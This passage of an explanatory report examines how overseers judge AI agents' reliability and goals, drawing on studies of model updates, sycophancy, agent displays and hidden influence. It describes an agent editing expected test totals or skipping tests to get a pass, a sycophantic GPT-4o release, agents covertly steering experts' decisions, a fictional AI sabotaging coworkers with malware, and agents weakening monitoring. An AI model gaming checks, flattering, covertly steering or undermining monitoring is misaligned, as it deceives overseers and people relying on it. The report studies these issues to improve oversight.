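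This is hard to reconcile with the fourth account, because these people had the evidence and their ratings did not change. It also seems to conflict with the ship experiments, where people with similar feedback did adjust. The results may differ because the participants answered different questions. After every ship, the students estimated the chance that the next answer would be correct. Every ten trials, Holland and Neyedli's participants rated how far they agreed that "I can trust the automated system". A person could notice more errors and still think the system worth trusting. A company that wants to know whether its overseers have noticed a change should therefore ask them how many of the next ten jobs they expect the agent to get right.

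### Seeing a change that never happened

In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), people made the opposite mistake. Twenty students in virtual-reality headsets watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one every four seconds. The robot put 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the objects in the right bin. Students pressed a button when they felt sure of the robot's reliability, which might then go up, go down or stay the same. They kept watching until they were confident which had happened.

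The students typically decided after watching the robot sort five to seven more objects. They were right 67 per cent of the time when reliability had changed by 50 points and 48 per cent when it had changed by 25. When nothing had changed, they were right only 36 per cent of the time and reported a change in the other cases. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right 33 per cent of the time.

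The formula for Ruth's checks shows that it takes five or six observations on average for the evidence to favour a change from 75 to 25 per cent by 20 to 1, but about 21 for a change from 75 to 50 per cent. The students therefore watched about long enough to detect the large changes, but only roughly a third as long as they needed to detect the small ones. They did not seem to realise that small changes take longer to confirm. Those who watched longer tended to be more accurate.

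Furuya and colleagues argue that the students would have done better by counting successes. When the robot's success rate rose from 50 to 75 per cent, a rule of reporting an improvement after at least four successes in six would have been right 83 per cent of the time, while the students were right half the time. This comparison somewhat overstates how good the rule is, because it would also report an improvement 34 per cent of the time when the robot stayed at 50 per cent.

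The students in the ship experiments were slow to respond to changes, while the students watching the robot reported them quickly. One possible reason is that the robot's observers were told to look for a change. If so, warning Ruth that her agent may have changed would make her notice more real changes, but she would also report more false ones unless she knew how many results to wait for.

### When a better agent makes the team worse

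An update can change which kinds of work an agent gets wrong, as well as how reliable it is overall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. If the doctor still relies on it for these patients, she may make worse decisions about some of them than she did with the old version.

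Their measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new errors.

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors followed a rule players could learn, such as always mislabelling blue squares. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent.

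In one group, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players did better than they would have without an update. In another group, the update introduced new errors, and the players did worse than if Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn the pattern.

The loss can be large. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares and Marvin is wrong about all of them. A player who has learned this accepts only the other 80 labels, which are all correct, and earns $3.20. After the update, Marvin gets every blue square right but makes 15 errors elsewhere. If she keeps to her old rule, she accepts 65 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, and earns $0.20, even though Marvin's accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 per cent. The compatibility score is 65/80, or about 0.81.

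An overseer who tracks only the agent's overall reliability would see no warning here, because the agent has improved. An overseer who checks only the work where it used to fail would be misled even more. If this player checked only the blue squares, she would see Marvin go from always wrong to always right.

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility in standard machine-learning models that predicted reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. They trained the old version of each model on 200 examples and the new version on 5,000. The new version always performed better, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version got wrong 60 per cent of the cases the old version had got right. These were small models, and the new versions had 25 times as much data, so the scores are a poor guide to how often an update makes a modern agent fail where it used to succeed.

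The researchers propose penalizing errors during training on cases the old version got right. Developers could make an update more compatible while losing little accuracy, but beyond a certain point the loss grew. A supplier that didn't want to change its training could still run both versions on the same thousand tasks and tell customers which kinds of task the new version did worse on.

### What users noticed and what tests showed

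In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the responses of a small group given the update with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision.

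The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the old version. Flattery can be detected faster than the falls in reliability in the earlier calculations because it can show in almost every reply, while a fall in reliability shows only when the agent fails. If the share of replies that open with a compliment rises from one in five to four in five, about four replies are enough to favour a change by 20 to 1. But people who notice flattery may not object to it. Those in the A/B test had presumably seen it too, and on the whole they liked it.

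Anthropic's Claude models got worse between August and early September 2025 because three separate infrastructure bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters into replies and made the system choose worse responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem looked like normal variation at first. Users complained before the company had found the cause, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

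The figures in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's report, suggest why. One bug affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent at its peak. If Claude normally got 90 per cent of requests right and every affected request failed, a user would have had to check more than 10,000 replies to detect the bug at first, and about 35 at its peak. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one request affected, so two colleagues could have disagreed about whether Claude had changed even though each was right about their own experience.

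Claude Code had a similar problem in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

| Dates | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Users said the agent seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
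| 16 to 20 April | Added an instruction to keep replies short | Worse code, with a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's use of the agent reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported on the backlash nine days before the company published its explanation.

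The bug that deleted reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and internal use. Two unrelated experiments inside the company helped to hide it. Users could see the agent repeating itself, which was more informative than a rise in failures because an agent that keeps doing this has probably lost track of what it was doing. The harm from shorter replies was harder to detect. Weeks of testing had found none, and the 3 per cent drop appeared only when Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. If that meant a fall in the success rate from 80 to 77 per cent, a user would have needed about 1,100 checked tasks to detect it.

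Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium. Some may have preferred faster replies, while others may have seen the message without connecting it to the quality of the work.

Companies publish explanations when complaints turn out to be justified, but false alarms leave much less of a record, so these cases don't show that users detect changes better than tests do. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), writing about a fault that affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours that August, remarked that complaints about declining models are often unfounded.

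Chance alone would produce many complaints that an agent has got worse. Suppose a million people each check 20 replies from an agent that is still 90 per cent reliable. About 11,000 of them will see six or more failures, enough to favour a drop to 70 per cent by at least 20 to 1. If the agent really does drop to 70 per cent, about 580,000 will see that many. A supplier that counted all these people could hardly miss the difference, even though any one of them could easily be mistaken. However, people who complain have often read other complaints, so their reports are not independent, and a news story can increase the number of complaints even if the agent has not changed.

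Ruth's agent works on her own company's database, so she can't rely on a crowd. She could keep 20 old jobs with known answers and rerun them whenever she suspects a change. That would give her about as much evidence in an afternoon as a month of checking one job in ten. But the jobs would have to cover the conditions in which the agent now fails. If none of them left the agent idle for an hour, Ruth would have missed the Claude Code bug, as Anthropic did in its own tests.

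## What overseers believe an agent is trying to do

Ruth could rerun 20 old jobs with known answers to check whether her agent still gets them right, but this wouldn't show what the agent is trying to do. An agent that aims to write correct code and one that aims only to get her approval will both do well whenever she approves only correct code.

Overseers' beliefs about an agent's aims are harder to correct than their beliefs about its competence. If an overseer overestimates the agent's reliability, enough careful checks will show her the mistake. If she is wrong about its aim, she could check a thousand successful jobs and learn nothing, because she would expect the same successes under either aim. An aim here can be just the outcome that an agent's actions keep tending towards when circumstances change, even if the agent has no wish or plan.

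### One edit, three readings

Suppose Ruth asks the agent to change how her company's software rounds tax on invoices. The agent writes correct code, but it also edits a file she never mentioned, which holds the invoice totals that the automated tests expect. The totals now match the new code, so the tests pass.

The agent may have changed the expected totals by mistake, perhaps by running a command that refreshed every file in the folder. It may have been overzealous, working out that the old totals were wrong under the new rule and correcting them without asking. Or it may have been trying to make the test pass rather than make the invoice correct, and copied in whatever totals the code produced.

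Because the code is correct, all three readings lead to the same file. To tell them apart, Ruth needs a case where the code is wrong. She could copy the project, plant an error in code that the agent can't change, and give the agent the same job. Then she could tell it that the file is a fixed check and run the job again.

| Reading | Total it writes when the code is wrong | What it does once told the file is a fixed check |
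|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The code's wrong total | Leaves the file alone and reports a failed test |
| Excess zeal | The correct total | Leaves the file alone and suggests new totals |
| Another goal | The code's wrong total | Gets a pass some other way, such as skipping the test |

Suppose Ruth starts by thinking a mistake is 60 per cent likely, zeal 35 per cent and another goal 5 per cent. The original edit doesn't change these figures. On the copy, the agent writes the code's wrong total. She considers this 90 per cent likely if the edit was a mistake or served another goal, and 10 per cent likely if it was zeal. The probability of zeal falls to about 6 per cent, but the probability of another goal rises only to about 7 per cent, because a mistake would make the result just as likely.

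She then tells the agent that the file is a fixed check, and it skips the test. If she thinks an agent trying to get a pass would do this 80 per cent of the time, and any other agent 5 per cent, her estimate that this agent is trying to get a pass rises to 56 per cent. That is only slightly better than even odds after two tests designed to identify its goal. Both tests also depend on the agent behaving on the copy as it would on the real project.

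Developers can face the same uncertainty about their own systems. In October 2026, OpenAI did not settle on an explanation for the behaviour of two agents that had weakened its monitoring.

### Treating an agent as if it had goals

Most people would approach Ruth's problem by asking what the agent wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting and explaining what a system does by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stance is a practical strategy. Someone who adopts it makes no claim about what the system really is.

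The case for the stance is that it lets overseers predict behaviour with little effort. Ruth can't work out what her agent will do from the billions of numbers inside its model. But if she supposes that it wants the tests to pass, she can predict that it may edit the expected totals, skip a slow test or write code that works only for the examples tested. Someone who doesn't think in terms of goals would see three unrelated bugs, and fixing one would give them no reason to look for the others.

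The objection to the stance is that people go beyond predicting what a system will do and come to believe it has a mind. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls the stance a harmless shortcut when applied to a thermostat but a source of real confusion when applied to language models, because their sophisticated replies keep people attributing a mind to them long after this has stopped being useful. Its main concern is users who believe that a chatbot cares about them. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people instinctively infer mental states in anything that can converse, and that this has created a major problem in how they use AI.

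These objections are mostly to the belief that an AI system really has a mind, which Dennett's strategy doesn't require. They still matter because an overseer who attributes a human goal to an agent tends to assume it has other human traits too. A colleague who changed the expected totals to get a pass would know he was cheating, would probably hide it, and might stop once someone caught him. Ruth can't assume any of this about the agent. It might list the edit in its report and do the same thing the next day.

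*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a more technical objection. The stance links beliefs, desires and actions, and an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. If a dog creeps into the kitchen, we can infer that it believes there is food there, because we know that dogs want food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two could explain its actions. If Ruth knew that her agent wanted correct invoices, she could infer that it believed the old totals were wrong. But she doesn't know its goal or its beliefs, so it may have believed the totals were right and wanted something else.

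Ruth could ask the agent, but its answer would be more text from the same model. According to the same paper, it is easy to catch a language model asserting one thing and then contradicting it. When a model only converses, it is unclear what evidence would show which statement reflects its real belief. Ruth is a little better off because her agent also acts, so she can compare its report with its command log.

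An explanation can also persuade people without being good evidence. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation or when they could ask for one, but less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. Ruth would get no such warning if the agent gave a fluent, sensible reason for an edit it had made for some other reason.

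The article calls treating AI like a person a "coping strategy" for dealing with complex, opaque systems. The strategy may often work well, but it can lead people to overlook differences between AI systems. Projecting human ability onto an agent causes a similar problem, except that in that case Ruth can eventually discover which tasks are hard for the agent by checking its answers.

People don't apply the stance as fully to AI as to other people. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read remarks that, taken literally, did not fit their context. When a remark came from an AI rather than a person, participants were less likely to treat it as deliberate irony and more likely to think the speaker had misunderstood the context. Brain recordings also suggested that they put less effort into working out what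 the AI meant. These responses varied with how sincere and trustworthy each participant thought AI was.

If the same habit applies to actions, Ruth will tend to read a strange edit as a mistake. That is often a sensible first guess, but if she settles on it, she has little reason to run the second test, which is the only one that could show whether the agent made a mistake or was pursuing a different goal.

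### A tool or a coworker?

Ruth's first guess may also depend on what she thinks an AI system is. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) studies how people make sense of AI in general. It uses "frame" in the sociological sense of an interpretation that circulates among journalists, companies and the public, whereas a frame in the data-frame model is one person's account of a particular situation.

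The researchers collected about 371,000 English-language newspaper articles published between January 2018 and June 2024, and 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They mapped words so that those with similar uses lay close together, and used the clusters to identify topics such as job replacement, companionship and existential risk. They then interviewed AI professionals about these topics, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part both times, so the 57 interviews cover 44 people.

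The researchers looked for patterns by moving back and forth between the texts, the interviews and earlier research, with no hypothesis to test. One result was a list of four difficulties that interviewees faced: keeping up with the pace of change, explaining AI to other groups, deciding who was responsible for its effects, and making trade-offs between goals. One interviewee, asked in 2023 about the future, said he was having difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend."

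They also identified three main debates. The first, about method, is whether AI should follow rules that experts write or learn from huge amounts of data. The second, about mind, is whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. The third, about morality, is mainly whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. People who engaged with moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks.

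The debate about whether AI has a mind is most relevant to Ruth's edited file. One interviewee, who dismissed the idea of an AI coworker as a marketing ploy and said, "to me, it's still a tool," would presumably see the edit as a malfunction. Another, who was willing to call a chatbot "an early proto-entity," might wonder what the agent was after. A researcher at a leading AI lab thought that even advanced systems probably had no overarching goal, and compared them to a cacophony of ten million personalities. This researcher might expect the agent's apparent aim to change from one session to the next.

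Anthis and colleagues found that people mostly placed AI on a single scale from tool to coworker. Earlier classifications used two scales, one for how much the user directs the work and one for how much of it the machine does. An agent that works for hours without direction but has no stable aims of its own is hard to place on a single scale. An overseer who rates the agent closer to "coworker" because it works independently may also start to assume it has a coworker's motives.

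People's views about AI minds also affect whom they blame. One interviewee, who had served on an AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard, argued that AI can't be an agent of evil when it is only doing as it was told, and that the blame belongs to whoever gave the order. His argument works well for a tool that carries out an order exactly, but it helps less with the edited file, because Ruth gave no order to change the totals.

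The study is better evidence of which ideas circulate than of how they affect oversight. The researchers state that they did not measure what frames cause. They recruited interviewees from people attending AI events on LinkedIn, 77 per cent of whom were men, and a single researcher coded the transcripts. The interviews ended in 2023, before most people had supervised an agent that could edit files on its own.

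### One bad AI and all the others

An overseer's opinion of an agent's intentions may also depend on what she has heard about other AI systems. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments that tested whether one AI's bad conduct lowers people's moral opinion of other AIs. Participants read about an AI assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software onto company equipment, disrupting its coworkers' work, so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

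In the first experiment, 720 participants read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant, then rated the assistant and its group. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant was an AI or a human called Ezal, and people rated AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows the average rating, from 1 to 7, of how likely each group was to act immorally.

| Group | After ordinary conduct | After bad conduct by one member |
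|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Reading about one bad assistant, whether human or AI, lowered people's opinion of similar assistants, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Reading about the bad AI also lowered their opinion of all AIs, but reading about the bad human had no significant effect on their opinion of humanity. After reading about the bad AI, people also thought AIs in general were less likely to act morally and less deserving of moral concern.

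Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. People's opinion of AIs fell further than their opinion of humans, but it started higher, so even after reading about the bad AI they thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally.

The asymmetry may also be less unfair than it sounds. Everyone has met thousands of people, so one more story should hardly affect their opinion of humanity. Most people have much less experience of AI, so their prior is weaker and the same story should move it further. The researchers similarly speculate that people lack the experience to have stable moral expectations of AI. Generalising from one agent to another can also be reasonable if both run on the same underlying model, because whatever caused the bad conduct in one may be present in the other, but it is harder to justify if they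 share only the label "AI".

A story about somebody else's agent could change how Ruth reads the edited file. Suppose it raises her initial probability that the agent is pursuing another goal from 5 to 15 per cent, with mistake at 55 and zeal at 30. The same two test results would then leave her 80 per cent sure that it was pursuing another goal, instead of 56. A starting belief has a lasting influence when successes are uninformative and tests are few.

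Participants in these experiments were told in the story that the assistant had acted deliberately, so they didn't have to work out what it was trying to do. The experiments therefore show how a judgement about one AI's intentions spreads to others, but not how people reach that judgement from an ambiguous act.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An agent can also steer a person's work without doing anything that looks wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a trial with 50 professionals in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, estimating how well an advisory programme for farmers had worked and recommending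 whether a fictional cooperative should expand or end it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the options for four decisions in the analysis on which competent people could disagree. Analysts could measure success by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' results directly, with adjustments, or compare changes in results over time. They could study all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

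For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned an option to favour.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. If the agent's preference had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. The result would fit a case in which the agent's preference determined 72 per cent of the decisions and the analysts matched it by chance on half of the remaining 28 per cent.

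The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But its four earlier leans alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds up, an agent could influence a conclusion mainly through the choices that lead to it, and an overseer who thought hard only about the final recommendation would miss most of that influence.

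Many analysts probably had no view for the agent to change. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that on 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other.

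The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetfulness doesn't explain this.

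Analysts who left the agent out of their justifications were not necessarily dishonest or confused, since someone who accepts a good argument can fairly give it as her reason. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts may have been persuaded or may just have gone along with the agent. In either case, a manager who read their justifications would not have learned that a different coin flip would probably have led to a different analysis. Looking for errors would not have revealed this either, because both options were defensible.

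The trial measured how far analysts deferred to the agent rather than how well they could detect bias. Cornelißen reports that none of them suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance, but they had been asked to analyse farm data, not to look for bias. They might have done better if warned. To test detection, researchers would tell analysts that only some agents had been assigned a bias, ask each analyst whether theirs had one, and count false alarms as well as correct answers.

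There are other reasons not to generalise too far. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, and they used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and experts in farming might have held firmer views about how to measure a harvest. Almost a third of the analysts had no more than two years' experience of analysis.

A lean might be hard to detect even with a warning, because agents have preferences that nobody assigned. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If an analyst's agent argued for one of these usual options, she would have almost no evidence of a hidden instruction, since an agent without one would nearly always have done the same. An argument for an unusual option would be much stronger evidence, but only if she knew what the agent normally preferred,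 which she could not have learned from a single session.

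## Does a better mental model make for better oversight?

An analyst who knew which options her agent usually favoured might have noticed when it argued for an unusual one. Cases like this support improving overseers' mental models of their agents. The rival approach is to build safeguards that work regardless of what overseers believe.

Suppose Ruth's agent finishes 100 jobs a week and she has time to check 20. Fifteen jobs are flawed, and 12 of those are among the week's 20 database changes. If she knows the agent is weak at databases, she can check those 20 jobs and find 12 flawed ones, four times as many as the three or so she would find by checking 20 jobs at random.

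Then the supplier updates the model, and all 15 flaws are now in other kinds of work. Ruth keeps checking the database changes, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the agent has improved. Random checks would still find about three flaws. Advocates of safeguards can add that overseers often revise their beliefs slowly, and that a correct belief doesn't guarantee action. Ruth already knew that her agent struggled with databases, yet she approved most of its database changes within a minute. Software that runs the payment test itself, or blocks an agent from deleting mail without approval, doesn't depend on what she thinks of the agent or how much time she has.

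But whoever decides which safeguards to build also relies on a mental model, and won't add a check for a failure they haven't imagined.

### Knowing where an AI fails

The case for improving overseers' beliefs about AI owes much to Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who argued that people need to know when an AI is wrong as well as how often. They call the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary:

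f(x, h(x)) = true if h(x) is the right answer for case x, and false otherwise

Here h(x) is the AI's answer. An overseer's mental model is her own version of this function, based only on the features of the case she can see.

The researchers proposed that people learn a boundary more easily if it is simple and has no exceptions. "Wrong about red squares" is simpler than "wrong about red squares and small circles". If the AI is wrong about only 90 per cent of red squares, the boundary is partly random, or stochastic.

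Bansal and colleagues tested this with the game in which players accept or reject labels from an AI called Marvin, hiring 25 online workers for each version. Players scored higher when one pair of features was enough to describe Marvin's errors than when it took two pairs. Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features. They also report that people formed better mental models when the pattern of Marvin's errors had no exceptions.

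Marvin was wrong about every small circle, and one player's record shows how they learned this. The player lost money on a small red circle and learned to reject those, then did the same with small blue ones. After one more mistake on a red circle, the player seems to have combined the two lessons, and made far fewer errors after about the 45th round.

Exceptions probably make this harder because one lucky success can persuade a player to drop a good rule. A wrong label lost players four times what a right one earned, so they should have rejected any label with more than a one in five chance of being wrong. A rule that holds nine times in ten is therefore well worth keeping, even after it fails once.

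The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those workers may have tried but failed to learn, like the people in Biswas and colleagues' experiment who never changed their estimates. The results are therefore better evidence of which boundaries are easier to learn than of how many people learn them.

A boundary can also be simple but depend on something the overseer can't see. If compaction explains what happened to Yue's inbox, the failure depended on how full the agent's context window was. Yue couldn't see that, so a series of such failures might have looked random to her.

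*Navigating AI Errors*, published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. Seven years after the Marvin experiments, there was still not much evidence about which patterns overseers can learn.

Overseers may not have to discover an AI's weaknesses for themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether it helps to tell people about them. In three experiments, 225 participants spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, and some had help from an AI that they were told was 90 per cent accurate. A third group had the same help, plus a note on 10 of the 30 items giving the AI's accuracy on items of that kind. These ten came from two categories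 in which the AI did much worse than usual.

The notes could improve the combined accuracy of the person and AI in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the items with notes, and they relied on it more for the other items, where it was usually right. Their ratings of how trustworthy and helpful the AI was did not change significantly, so a survey about trust would not have shown the benefit.

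This is stronger evidence than Gero and colleagues' finding that people who won more often at a word game had more accurate models of the AI, because here the researchers supplied the knowledge and then measured its effect. But the benefit depended on the task. A note adds little if the AI's mistakes are already obvious, or if the person can't supply the right answer after the warning. Not being able to supply the right answer may explain why the lessons in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* did not make the human-AI team more accurate.

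### When an explanation backfired

Explaining how a system works is different from telling people where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested phrases and sentences. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant (what the researchers call a functional description). The other half watched a nine-minute video that also covered how it worked (a structural description), including that a language model produced a set of suggestions and the system filtered them before showing any. The researchers deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

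The researchers expected the people with the structural description to accept fewer flawed suggestions and write cleaner letters. In an earlier pilot with eight people, 11 per cent of the suggestions this group accepted contained mistakes, compared with 22 per cent of those the functional group accepted.

The full experiment had the opposite result. The structural group did better on quiz questions about how the assistant worked, but accepted a larger number of flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The writing checker Grammarly also found more errors per word in those letters. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and their letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

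Rismani and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard how the assistant worked may have overtrusted it. This group did rate it as easier to use, though the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested. The structural group also had fewer native English speakers (10 of 24) than the functional group (16 of 24). Native language had no significant effect on how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but an effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 48. The longer video may also have left people less attentive.

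A simpler explanation for the lack of benefit is that the extra information had little to do with the mistakes. Knowing how a language model continues a sentence doesn't help anyone spot a wrong verb ending. Telling people that the system filtered its suggestions may even have implied that it had removed the bad ones. In interviews, people in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so most of them already knew what they needed to, that the suggestions could be wrong. The experiment counts against the idea that any improvement in a mental model improves oversight, but not against Cabrera and colleagues' narrower finding about specific weaknesses.

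Rismani and colleagues conclude that designers should put less effort into explaining such systems and more into features that indicate the quality of a suggestion, prompt reflection or offer alternatives. Participants did say they felt in control because of what the interface let them do, such as asking for suggestions only when they wanted them. But everyone used the same interface, so the experiment did not test whether a different one would have helped them catch more mistakes.

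### A better display of an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) changed the interface of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. Its display lists the planned steps, every action and regular summaries, alongside screenshots of the pages it visited.

In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none reached the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants found the display long and repetitive, especially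 when they returned to a task after doing something else.

The second study tested three shorter displays on tasks the agent had already finished. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Citation was a written summary with links to screenshots, and Specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

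| Display | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

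For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages in the full record. Another 12 people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
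| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but a calculation from the published averages shows that they did not find more of them. Both extra correct judgements came from right answers that people no longer rejected. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

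With 12 participants, the differences in speed and overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Several said they would not do this in everyday use.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside requirements may have raised people's confidence. The researchers had added the ticks by hand, following the agent's own record, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. The tick was no better at revealing such errors than a report that the tests had passed. The display was meant to make checking easier, but it also gave people a new reason to accept the agent's account of its own work.

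### Comparing five remedies

Several practical measures can improve both overseers' beliefs about an agent and an organisation's safeguards to some degree. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and much of it comes from studies that did not involve agents.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Did it involve an agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance records by type of task | Cabrera and colleagues | No, AI classifiers | Better joint accuracy, depending on the task |
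| Probing with known answers | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | Yes | Users hoped to learn by trial and error, but the study did not measure whether they would |
| Planted errors, with results shown afterwards | Dissanayake and colleagues | Yes, a coding agent | More defects fixed in the second round, perhaps because of practice |
| Notices of model changes | Pesenti and colleagues, second experiment | No, an AI that located faces | No carryover from before the update, but no group without a notice |
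| Prompts to consider being wrong | Lehman and Veinott | No AI | Judgements changed, but there were no right answers to check them against |

**Performance records** would show Ruth that her agent gets, say, 95 per cent of bug fixes right and 70 per cent of database changes. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping such notes short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making clear what the person should do. It is hard to get enough data on each type of task. Even if ten checked jobs contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be about one in four. The categories also have to match the error boundary. A record for "sorting email" would have reassured Yue, because it would not have separated small inboxes from large ones.

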